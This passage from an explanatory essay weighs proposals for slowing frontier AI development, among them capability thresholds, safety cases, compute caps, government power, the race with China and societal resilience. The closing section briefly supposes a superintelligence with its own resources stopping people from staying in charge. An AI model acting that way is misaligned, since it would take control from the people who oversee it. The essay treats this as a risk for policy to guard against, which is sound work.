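Amodei would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a similar plan, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before using it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would end up approving models based on confusing and disputed judgements.

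Larsen and Dean's cap avoids those judgements, because an auditor only has to check what a company uses its computers for. But it restricts harmless research along with dangerous research, and a company might relabel one kind as the other. The cap would also have less effect if researchers learned to do more with small experiments. Still, it has a large advantage over rules that depend on a science of AI safety that doesn't exist yet, because auditors can check compliance now. A government could use the cap as a general limit and outside evaluation for particular models.

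### State power and lost benefits

A government that can stop AI research can also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of badly designed rules that let a government slow down every company except one it favours. That company, or the government itself, could then gain a lead that makes domination possible.

Leaving the decision to the companies concentrates power too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader. Lifland accepts that letting a government block models has many serious problems, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process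 to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Uniform rules would also help, because it is harder for a government to favour one company when the same published limit applies to all.

Slower progress also means that people wait longer for new medicines and other inventions. How much they lose depends on what slows down. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Customers would get considerably more use out of existing AI while they waited for better models. But some cures may need AI that doesn't exist yet, and the extra compute for customers wouldn't help people who die before that AI arrives. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends mainly on how much danger it removes, and people disagree about that number more than any other.

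### Rivals who do not slow down

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to break the agreement. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Semafor reports that an executive said at the time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A law could solve the problem within one country by binding every company at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, even though the larger aim is an international agreement. An agreement between countries would need a way to detect cheating. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic accepts this and has pointed to nuclear missile treaties as a loose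 model. The magazine also quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the company really wants to slow down.

Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions because it is ahead of China and can restrict China's access to chips. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China.

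Their disagreement is largely about how long safety work will take. A lead of 6 to 12 months would allow several six-week delays, but not a five-year one. Amodei's position is reasonable if about a year of extra work would be enough. If more is needed, domestic measures can only provide time to reach an agreement, and a country that uses up its lead without seeking one will have little left to bargain with.

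### Resilience instead of control

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people can keep AI from gaining dangerous power, would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They favour stronger cybersecurity and defences against disease, better incident reporting, and wider use of AI by defenders. They worry that restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and mean that one mistake or theft could affect everyone.

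Resilience is a strong approach to the first two cases. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether a criminal, one AI or a thousand copies carried it out, and its staff don't need to predict which. Chan and colleagues' third priority consists largely of measures like this. But recovery requires people to still be in charge afterwards, which a superintelligence with its own resources might prevent. Defences also take years to build, so a fast takeoff could arrive before they were ready. Someone who prefers resilience therefore has a reason to support at least a modest slowdown, provided it doesn't leave advanced AI in the hands of one company or government.
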